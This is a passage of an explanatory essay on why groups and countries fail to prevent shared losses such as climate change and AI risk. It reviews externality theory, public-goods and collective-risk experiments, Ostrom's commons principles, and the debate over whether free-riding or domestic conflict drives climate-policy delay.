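Leaving costs to others also affects which technologies get developed. In Leigh's simple model, the risk of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capabilities and falls with the stock of defences. A company that builds a more powerful AI model can sell it, and a country may gain a military advantage from it. A better defence also helps rivals and later generations, so its inventor gets a smaller share of the benefit. Companies and countries therefore invest too much in capabilities and too little in defences, even if everybody estimates the danger correctly.

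AI companies probably have more reason to invest in some kinds of safety than others. Customers will pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to work on reliability. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hit everyone, including people who never bought their products.

Leigh's account relies heavily on costs being shifted to others, but his other two reasons have little to do with that. The first is uncertainty. Policymakers have no past extinctions to learn from, so they may underestimate the risk. They may also overestimate it, and the lecture doesn't show which error is more common. Leigh argues that uncertainty favours caution when there would be no second chance. The second reason is electoral politics, because the response to a crisis is easier to see than successful prevention.

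### A missing price, a failed bargain or a deliberate strategy?

Economists who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about why costs end up on other people. One view, usually traced to Arthur Pigou, is that harming others has no price, and that a tax equal to the damage would supply one. Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, disputes the usual history of an unbroken tradition from Pigou to the present, but the idea of taxing harm is still closely associated with Pigou.

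Ronald Coase thought costs are left to others when people fail to bargain. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's fields. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the rancher gives up that money if he keeps the animal. In both cases he will keep the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs. The law affects which of the two ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

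The result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He accepted that direct regulation might be better when smoke affects a vast number of people. But he thought the aim should be to produce the most value overall rather than to stop all harm, because stopping the cattle would hurt the rancher.

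Climate change and AI are very different from Coase's example of the rancher and the farmer. Billions of people would have to bargain with the polluters or developers, each of them could leave the paying to others, and future generations couldn't take part. Coase's theory therefore helps explain why private deals won't solve these problems, even though people often cite it in favor of such deals.

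The economist K. William Kapp saw shifting costs onto others as part of how businesses make a profit. *Kapp-and-Trade Unions* (2015), a post on the blog EconoSpeak, traces this idea to his book *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950) and quotes Joan Martinez-Alier's summary that externalities are "not so much market failures as cost-shifting successes". According to *The Social Costs of Business Enterprise*, Exploring Economics' summary of his work, Kapp considered these costs pervasive and intentional, whereas the usual theory treats them as accidental exceptions. The essay *Social Costs* reports that he also doubted that bargaining or calculations based on market prices could solve the problem.

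Evidence could help decide between these views. If Coase is right, two neighbours with clear legal rights should settle their dispute without a tax, and a change in who is liable should alter who pays but not how much damage occurs. Economists have tested this in experiments and in real disputes, and *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) surveys these tests. They can show whether small groups bargain well, but they provide little evidence about problems that involve billions of people.

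Pigou's account predicts that a firm taxed for a harm will reduce it wherever that costs less than the tax. If Kapp is right, many firms will look for another way to leave the harm to outsiders, for instance by moving to a country without the tax or switching to a pollutant it doesn't cover. Lobbying against a tax is weak evidence for Kapp, since almost any firm would rather avoid a new bill. Company records would be much stronger evidence if they showed that managers knew about a harm, could have prevented it cheaply and spent money on hiding it instead.

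A company might begin by causing harm it doesn't know about, then defend the practice once it learns how much prevention would cost. Competition can also blur the difference between intention and neglect, because a manager who would prefer to pay for prevention may lose customers to a rival who doesn't. That manager knowingly leaves costs to others but would welcome a rule that bound both firms. The AI executives who have called for a slowdown may be in this position, but how they respond to a specific law that would limit their own company is better evidence of this than their call for a slowdown.

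## Do people in experiments let a shared loss happen?

People who cared only about their own gains would never pay into a shared project that returned less to them than they put in. Economists and psychologists have tested this prediction for about half a century, mostly with the public-goods game. In the version used in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), each of four players received 20 tokens worth real money. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each player would end with 32 tokens, but a player who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything would end with 44.

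Most players contribute something. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of early experiments found average contributions of 40 to 60 percent of players' money in single games and opening rounds. Contributions fall as players repeat the game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), groups played ten rounds, and in the last round 53 to 75 percent of players contributed nothing.

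James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when he restarted the game. That wouldn't happen if the decline came only from confused players gradually learning that keeping the money pays better. Fischbacher and colleagues studied how players respond to one another by asking 44 students in Zurich how many tokens they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. These answers determined what one randomly chosen member of each group contributed, so students had a reason to answer honestly. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing whatever the others did, and six increased their contributions only up to a point.

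Cooperation can collapse even in a group with no free riders, because most conditional cooperators give slightly less than the others do. If everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 90 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, each person will be giving less than 4 by the tenth round. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) studied 140 students, of whom 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders. They concluded that contributions fell mainly because people only partly matched what others gave.

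Some people who seem to cooperate may just misunderstand the game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues reported in 2016 that many players matched others' contributions even when playing with computers, which can't benefit from generosity. The Zurich students had all answered ten test questions correctly before they played, but someone can calculate a payoff correctly without noticing which choice earns the most.

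### Punishment and communication

In the basic game, a conditional cooperator who is annoyed by a free rider can only respond by giving less, which also hurts everyone who contributed. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a World Bank background paper, recommended letting cooperators punish free riders without withdrawing their own cooperation. Fehr and Gächter had tried this in experiments where, after each round, players saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Many players paid to punish even in the last round, or when they were unlikely to meet the same people again, which purely selfish players would not do. In groups that kept the same four members, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything in the final round.

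However, punishment costs both sides money. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 7,100 people under 360 sets of rules. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of players' money, but group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes everything. In a second round of experiments with new rules, the effect on group earnings ranged from a rise of 29 percent to a fall of 44 percent. Whether players could chat was the best predictor of whether punishment would help.

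Communication can help even without punishment. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which results were better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders, but it made the other players more willing to keep paying when the group fell behind.

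### A target the group has to reach

The standard game is about sharing a gain, but "The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change" (2008), by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, introduced a game about avoiding a loss. Six students each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, an average of €20 each, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing their remaining money. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities of loss.

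| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Average payout if everyone pays €20 | Average payout if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the first row shows people failing to protect their own interests, though people often cite this experiment as evidence that groups fail to prevent disasters. With a 10 percent chance of loss, the students earned more on average by giving up on the target. A group that does nothing about a small risk may have decided that prevention costs too much.

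Even in the first row, the free-rider model doesn't fully explain the failures. If the other five players each pay €20, the sixth can expect to keep €20 by paying and only €4 by refusing, so a selfish player should pay. Refusing leaves a player better off only if somebody else will cover the gap. The groups that failed seem to have had trouble agreeing on who would pay how much, which is hard without talking.

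Milinski repeated the game at 90 percent with Stefania Innocenti, and the Max Planck Society announced the study in January in *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026). This time 30 groups of British students played the basic version, and most reached the target. Another 60 groups also faced losses along the way if they fell behind schedule. These losses were meant to resemble the damage from extreme weather. In half of these groups, each loss was £1 per player, and in the other half the losses rose from £1 to £16.

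The interim losses made little difference to the final outcome. Milinski and Innocenti report in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* that contributions rose just before a possible loss and fell afterwards. Only 21 of the 60 groups avoided every interim loss, although staying on schedule would have cost them nothing extra. This is some evidence against the hope that people will do enough about climate change once they feel its effects.

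Whether a group succeeded depended more on who was in it. Of the 540 players, 190 paid less than their £20 share, and in most groups the others made up the difference. Groups with too many low contributors were more likely to miss the target. Milinski and Innocenti call all the low contributors "extortioners", even those who gave nearly £20. The Max Planck Society says they "cannot be disciplined", but the experiment doesn't show this, because the interim losses fell equally on everyone in the group and nobody faced a penalty for their own low contributions.

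### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

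In half of the groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid. Some groups also faced an uncertain loss of €10 to €20. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged a personal amount, but neither was binding.

| What players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average purchase per player | Groups that avoided the loss |
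|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 152 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 166 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

The difference comes from how much one player's chips change the chance of disaster. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth player can prevent a loss of €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment, a €1 chip returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the whole group, so a selfish player won't buy it.

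Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because the last few chips still determine whether the group is safe. By the same arithmetic, cooperation should return if scientists can narrow the range of possible thresholds enough. If that range were only 15 chips wide, each extra chip within it would be worth slightly more than €1 to its buyer. Barrett and Dannenberg later confirmed in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fails when it is large.

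The theory predicts that selfish players facing an unknown threshold will buy nothing, but more than a third of the students still bought all ten cheap chips and no others. An uncertain threshold also leads to more cooperation than no threshold at all, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

Barrett and Dannenberg expected countries to set a goal, pledge less than it required and then do less than they had pledged, as the students who didn't know the threshold had done. UNEP's latest figures fit this prediction. Governments have pledged less than their own temperature goal requires, and their current policies fall short of those pledges. But a government that gave in to its coal industry would produce the same pattern, so the figures don't show that uncertainty about the threshold is the cause.

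### When the reward comes late or goes to someone else

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1995 that people alive today would have to pay for climate protection while later generations received most of the benefit. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) describes an experiment based on this problem. Groups of six again had €40 each and a target of €120. Players kept whatever they didn't contribute, and each member of a successful group earned another €45. If a group missed the target, its members had a 90 percent chance of losing this extra money.

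The groups differed in what would happen to the €45. Some players would receive it the next day and others after seven weeks, while in the remaining groups the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results:

| What happened to the €45 | Groups that reached the target | Average group contribution |
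|---|---|---|
| Players received it the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Players received it seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| It paid for oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

With so few groups, the difference between seven successes and four could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, ordinary impatience probably doesn't explain it. A player whose €20 secured the target could expect to gain about €40, and few people value money received in seven weeks at less than half the same amount today. Players may instead have doubted that the others would wait.

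The failure of all eleven oak-tree groups is much harder to explain by chance. But the benefit of the trees both came decades later and went to other people, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the groups failed because people care less about the future or because they leave costs to others. A version in which strangers received the €45 the next day would help separate these explanations.

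Players in the oak-tree groups gave an average of €9.50 each, almost a quarter of their money, although a selfish player would have given nothing. One group raised €116. Players gave anonymously and had no way to reward or punish one another. They were willing to give something up for future generations, but not enough to reach the target.

### Leaving something for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues had successive groups of players share a resource. Each group, or "generation", had five members and a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, all later generations got nothing. Another generation had an 80 percent chance of following, but the current players gained nothing by leaving it anything.

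Most players (68 percent) took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 pools that were due to have a second generation, only 4 survived the first, and none lasted until the fourth. In most of the groups that failed, only a minority of members took too much.

Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take. Each of the five members proposed an amount, and all of them received the median. Selfish players would still have voted to take everything, because leaving units for the next generation earned them nothing. But all 20 pools survived for as long as the game lasted.

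Voting works so well because it requires only a majority of cooperators. If 68 percent of people are cooperators and groups of five form at random, only about 15 percent of groups will be made up entirely of cooperators, but about 81 percent will have at least three. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 percent, probably because people no longer had to worry that others would take advantage of them. At that share, almost 99 percent of groups would have a cooperative majority.

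The vote worked well only when it bound everyone. In another version of the experiment, three members followed a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In simulations of 15 generations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 percent of pools survived under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent under the full one. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited the emissions of only some countries.

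Voting also worked less well when groups had to give up more to save the pool. For every 10 units that the researchers cut from the total a group could safely take, the chance that the pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points. A majority that votes for a small sacrifice may therefore reject a larger one.

### Villages that protected their commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. They had managed this without a private owner or orders from the state, although Garrett Hardin had expected herdsmen to ruin a common pasture. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. An official fined those who broke the rule and kept half the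 money.

Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, drew lots for fishing spots and then moved to the next spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose day it was. Elinor Ostrom, who studied Alanya, also studied failures, including overfished waters elsewhere in Turkey.

She found eight conditions, which she called design principles, that successful communities tended to share:

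- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most of those affected by the rules can help change them.
- The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- There are cheap, quick ways to settle disputes.
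- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Large systems are built up from smaller ones, each with its own responsibilities.

In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of these principles and found that the evidence mostly supported them. It is harder to tell whether good rules are what protects a shared pasture, because a village whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to write such rules and to protect the pasture.

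Experiments help here because researchers can assign rules to groups at random. Fehr and Gächter's results suggest that penalties increase contributions, and the voting experiment shows how much it matters that the rules bind everyone. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups did much better when they could talk and choose their own penalties than when they could only punish one another.

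In dealing with climate change, countries meet some of Ostrom's conditions. They write their own agreements and can estimate one another's emissions fairly well. But they can't keep anyone from using the atmosphere, and the Paris Agreement has no penalties for missing a target. Ostrom later argued for acting on climate change at many levels at once, from towns to international treaties, instead of waiting for a single global solution.

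### Do the results apply to countries?

In most of these games, the researchers told players the rules and the odds, and often checked that they understood them. Groups still failed, so people can let a shared loss happen even when they haven't misjudged the danger. The experiments can't show how much misjudgement contributes to such failures outside the laboratory, because they were designed to remove most of it.

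*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies that used such games to study climate change. Of these, 92 recruited only students, and just 21 recruited people of particular interest, such as climate policymakers or residents of affected communities. About half of the games had fewer than 200 participants.

The small stakes in these experiments may not matter much. Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser found in 2008 that raising the stakes in a public-goods game didn't significantly change contributions. But even the higher stakes in such experiments are tiny compared with those of closing a coal mine, and Hauser and colleagues' results suggest that people cooperate less when it means giving up a larger share of what they could have.

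In a group of six, each player is responsible for a sixth of the target and can see how the others behave, whereas a single citizen among millions has almost no effect on emissions. Countries are closer to the players in this respect, since China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce more than half of global emissions. But their leaders are spending other people's money and have to answer to voters and industries at home.

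Martin and colleagues are most concerned that the games leave out important features of climate change. Players usually pay money into a fund and know exactly what it is for. Outside the laboratory, people mostly cause emissions as a side effect of driving, heating or eating, and often don't know how large the effect is. Their review mentions two studies that compared people's choices in a game with the amount they gave to buy carbon credits, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Both suggested that cooperation in a game may be a poor guide to how much people will do for the climate.

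It also cites an experiment in which people contributed less when they gave effort instead of money. If that holds more widely, games played with money may overstate how willing people are to change their habits. On the other hand, 141 of the studies allowed no communication, while governments negotiate constantly, so most games may make cooperation between countries look harder than it is. But Barrett and Dannenberg's students could exchange proposals and pledges, and they still failed whenever the threshold was uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore favour treaties that make joining worthwhile for each country, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out.

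## Do countries delay because others would free-ride, or because of conflict at home?

No world government can make countries join a climate treaty or punish them for breaking one, so a treaty lasts only if each member is better off staying in than leaving. Barrett (1994) concluded from this, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. This became the standard explanation for weak climate policy, but some political scientists now think the main obstacle is conflict inside countries.

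### Why treaties are small or shallow

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of emissions that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. Cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country that cares only about itself will cut 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than the extra benefit it gets. Members of a treaty also count one another's benefits, so they cut 3 units each if there are three of them, and 10 each if there are ten.

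| Members of the treaty | Cut by each member | Total cut by all ten countries | Net gain to each member | Net gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members cut less, since they stop counting the benefits to the country that left. When one of four members leaves, the total cut falls from 22 to 16, so that country loses 6 in benefits, but it saves 7.5 by making smaller cuts itself. The treaty therefore shrinks to three members. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) also gives three as the limit for models of this kind, however many countries there are. But the limit depends on the problem. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) finds that three countries can be too many for some problems,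 while 200 can cooperate fully on others.

A less ambitious treaty can attract more members. Suppose the members agree to make only 30 percent of the cuts that would be best for them as a group. All ten countries will then join and cut 3 units each. Each gains 25.5, while a country that left would gain only 24.8. The total cut is 30, almost twice what the deep treaty with three members achieves but less than a third of what full cooperation would achieve.

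The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for some countries, while the Paris Agreement lets almost every country choose its own. Barrett notes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that although Kyoto was legally binding, the United States stayed out and Canada withdrew when it was likely to miss its target. He describes Paris as self-enforcing because it is voluntary. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argued that a better treaty would have to make countries both join and comply.

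The model fits both treaties, but Harstad points out that two global climate agreements are too few to learn much from. Other theories could also explain why one was narrow and the other weak.

### Do governments wait for one another?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; final version published in 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger test whether governments behave as if free-riding were their main concern. If it were, we would expect them to hold back until a treaty restrains free riders, to adopt policies in return for what others do, and to defect if a country as important as the United States did.

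Aklin and Mildenberger examined policy data and archives, interviewed officials, and found little support for these predictions. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty existed to prevent free-riding.

Several governments have acted on climate change without waiting for others. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before countries had signed the first UN climate convention. President George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, but the European Union ratified it the next year and opened its carbon market in 2005. Australia joined the protocol in 2007, after voters replaced the government, although the United States was still outside it.

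Each prediction also has a weaker form. A treaty might lead governments to do somewhat more than they otherwise would, one country's policy might make another's a little more likely, and a defection might slow others down without stopping them. These claims are harder to reject, but Aklin and Mildenberger argue that conflicts inside countries could produce the same patterns. For example, a government that weakens its policy after an American withdrawal may be reacting to the withdrawal itself, or to pressure from its own coal industry, which uses the withdrawal as an argument.

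In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected that the standard models of free-riding predict neither reciprocity nor complete inaction without a treaty. In the ten-country example, every country still cuts 1 unit when there is no treaty, and a country outside the treaty cuts 1 unit whatever the members do. If each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the one before, free-riding models predict the opposite of reciprocity. Barrett explained in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that each country then does best to cut less as others cut more, so an American defection should lead other countries to do slightly more.

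This objection is correct about the models. But politicians often argue that acting makes no sense until China or the United States acts, and that argument does imply reciprocity. The historical record is evidence against the politicians' argument, but not against Barrett's model.

In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied that they still saw no good evidence that free-riding drives climate policy. If the free-riding explanation is compatible with almost any response to other countries' actions, its supporters need to find another pattern that free-riding would produce and domestic conflict would not.

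### Large countries should do more

One such pattern is that countries with more people should set higher carbon prices. A country that cares only about its own people should set a carbon price equal to the damage that a tonne of emissions does to them. A country with ten times as many people suffers about ten times the damage, so its price should be ten times as high. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) shows that this holds under a wide range of assumptions about costs and damage. If countries can form a treaty, the difference grows, because the largest countries are the most likely to join.

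Their comparison of three rich countries shows how badly the prediction can fail:

| Country | Population in 2020 | Carbon price predicted, relative to Sweden's | Average carbon price in 2020, per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 331 million | 33 times | $0.73 |
| Japan | 126 million | 13 times | $1.93 |
| Sweden | 10 million | 1 | $67.40 |

Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon prices. The result was the same when they left out China and India, looked only at Europe, or included only countries with a carbon price. It also held when they controlled for income, the share of energy from fossil fuels, expected climate damage and several other factors.

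A carbon price is an incomplete measure of policy. The United States has relied more on subsidies and regulations, so its price of $0.73 understates its efforts. European countries also make many climate decisions together, so they may behave like one country of 450 million people. But Sweden introduced its carbon tax before it joined the European Union, and neither point comes close to explaining why Sweden, which should have had the lowest price of the three, had the highest.

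These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and Zeckhauser, who found that larger economies pledged disproportionately large cuts before the Paris conference. One possible reason is that Chen and Zeckhauser studied pledges, while Schmidt and colleagues studied the prices that companies and households pay. Free-riding may influence what governments pledge in negotiations more than the policies they adopt at home.

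Experts also seem to doubt that free-riding is the main problem. In a 2020 survey cited by Schmidt and colleagues, specialists from the UN climate convention and its scientific panel considered opposition from special interests, such as high-emission industries, the most important obstacle to climate policy. They rated free-riding as very important less often than most of the other obstacles.

### Who loses at home

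Suppose a climate policy would cost 10,000 coal miners $50,000 each and save 100 million other people $10 each. The country would gain a net $500 million. But each miner has 5,000 times as much at stake as each person who benefits, so the miners are much more likely to organise, donate and vote on the issue. Aklin and Mildenberger think this kind of distributive conflict explains climate policy better than free-riding does.

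In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Mildenberger argued that carbon-intensive industries are especially hard to defeat because they have allies on both sides of politics. Their owners and managers tend to have influence in conservative parties, and their unions in left-wing parties, so the industries have influence whichever side wins an election. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, shot a copy of his own party's climate bill in a 2010 campaign advert to show that he opposed it.

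The House of Representatives passed that bill, known as Waxman-Markey, by 219 votes to 212 in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. They used share prices to work out which companies investors expected to gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with what the companies spent on lobbying. Robert Brulle calculated in 2018 that organisations had spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, and that fossil-fuel, transport and utility companies had outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

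Some of these companies understood the danger well. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared warming forecasts made by ExxonMobil's own scientists from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and found that 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate. Meanwhile, the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Records like these support Kapp's view that businesses deliberately shift costs onto others. They also show that distributive conflict and cost-offloading are compatible explanations, because companies that fight climate policy are often defending their ability to leave costs to other people. Aklin and Mildenberger dispute only the claim that free-riding *between countries* holds policy back.

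If conflict at home explains the delay, a country's policy should change when power shifts between its high-carbon and low-carbon interests. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, and each reversal came after the White House changed parties. The country's share of the damage from global warming can't have changed much in those ten years, so its incentive to free-ride was about the same throughout.

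Germany's 2020 law to end coal power by 2038 came with up to €40 billion for coal regions and more than €4 billion for the companies that owned the plants. A government that mainly wanted to free-ride on other countries would have no reason to pay so much to overcome opposition at home.

But distributive conflict doesn't explain everything. As low-carbon industries grow, we would expect their owners and workers to lobby for them. Yet in 2025 Republicans in Congress ended many of the American tax credits for clean energy, even though most of the investment the credits had attracted was in Republican districts. Party loyalty and ideology evidently mattered too. The explanation can also become circular, because anyone can say after the fact that the winning side must have been stronger. Meng and Rode's study is more convincing because its measure of what each company had at stake didn't depend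 on the outcome.

Free-riding may also make distributive conflict harder to resolve. A policy might cost a coal region 10 and bring the world 50. If 20 of that benefit stays in the country, the winners can compensate the coal region in full and still be 10 ahead. If only 5 stays, they can't, and the country is better off refusing the policy. So whether compensation could work depends on how much of the benefit from cutting emissions stays in the country that pays for it.

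### Would a large country gain by acting alone?

According to Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, a country gains about ten times as much from cutting its own emissions as economists usually think. They estimate the domestic cost of carbon, the economic loss that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes within a single country or region. A government that looks after only its own population should make every cut that costs less than this amount per tonne.

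Bilal and Känzig estimate that a 1°C rise in global temperature lowers output per person by more than 10 percent at the peak of the effect, in both the United States and the European Union. They tracked output for ten years after unexpected changes in global temperature between 1960 and 2019, which come from natural causes such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Earlier studies mostly compared each country's economy in its own warmer and cooler years. Bilal and Känzig think the effect is so large because droughts, heat waves and storms are closely linked to global temperature but only weakly to local temperature.

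To find out how much decarbonisation would pay for itself, they compared the damage with estimates of what it would cost to cut emissions by 2050:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic cost of carbon, using global temperature | $226 per tonne | $216 per tonne |
| Domestic cost of carbon, using local temperature | $22 per tonne | $28 per tonne |
| Share of the economy worth decarbonising alone, using global temperature | 86 percent | 84 percent |
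| Share of the economy worth decarbonising alone, using local temperature | 30 percent | 32 percent |

About 23 percent of the cuts would be worthwhile even if climate change did no damage, because some clean technology is already as cheap as what it replaces. Free-riding can't explain why a country would fail to make those cuts.

The damage estimates are open to serious doubt. They come from only sixty years of data, and Bilal and Känzig advise some caution because the margins of error are wide. Global temperature usually varies naturally by no more than a few tenths of a degree from one year to the next, so estimating the effect of a full degree means scaling up from much smaller changes. El Niño also shifts rainfall in ways that gradual warming may not, and people have more time to adapt to gradual warming. Some strong El Niños coincided with economic crises that had other causes, such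 as the oil shock of 1973 and the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Bilal and Känzig control for oil prices and recessions, but with so few strong El Niños it is hard to be sure that these controls are enough.

Their estimates also imply that a further 2°C of warming by 2100 would leave output 51 percent lower than it would otherwise be. That is possible, but sixty years of data from two economies isn't enough to establish it.

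If Bilal and Känzig are right, the United States and the European Union have no selfish reason to wait for others before making most of their cuts, so free-riding between countries can't explain why they delay those cuts. It could still explain inaction in small countries, which suffer only a small share of the damage. It could also explain why large countries stop short of what would be best for the world, since Bilal and Känzig estimate the worldwide damage from a tonne at $1,367, six times the American share.

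But Bilal and Känzig count losses far into the future and discount them at 2 percent a year, which means much of the benefit goes to Americans and Europeans who have not yet been born. Even if the estimates are correct, people alive today may be leaving costs to their own descendants.

By either method, the domestic cost of carbon is similar in the United States and the European Union, so the two have similar incentives to free-ride. Free-riding may hold both of them back, but it can't explain why the European Union has a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050 while the United States has left the Paris Agreement.

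### Why countries tighten their policies together

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that governments do more about climate change when other governments do more. If they were free-riding in the way Barrett described, they would do less. Using records of climate laws in about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024, he shows that when other countries passed 10 percent more laws in one year, a country was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to pass one the next year. The strictness of environmental policy followed the same pattern in the 40 to 50 countries for which he had data.

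Melnick also looked at how other countries responded to American presidential elections. If they were free-riding, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, to make up for weaker American policy, and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. But there was no clear change after 2016, and after Biden's election the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points. The average monthly chance over the period was about 12 percent.

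His explanation is that governments learn from one another. Nobody knows how beneficial a switch to clean energy will be, but each government has some information of its own. When one country makes a large effort, others take it as a sign that the switch is worthwhile. In Melnick's model, this encourages them to do more, while the usual temptation to free-ride encourages them to do less. The effect of learning is stronger when a government's added optimism outweighs its reluctance to spend money on policies that might fail. South Korea's ruling party, for example, used the European Union's Green Deal as a model for its own plan in 2020.

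Falling prices could produce the same pattern even if governments learned nothing from each other. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper everywhere during this period, which made strict policies easier to adopt in many countries at once. The 2020 result is also hard to interpret, because governments were writing recovery plans after the first wave of Covid-19 and preparing new pledges for the 2021 climate summit. Melnick controls for steady trends within each country, but he presents the correlations as a check on the theory's assumptions and does not claim that one country's laws caused another's.

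He does have some evidence about beliefs. In 31 countries in Europe and Latin America, policy was stricter when more people considered climate change a serious problem. About 900 climate negotiators and scientists also rated other countries' pledges in 2020 and 2021, and the countries they rated as more ambitious had slightly stricter policies over the next three years. This fits the learning theory, but the experts may just have been good at telling which governments were serious.

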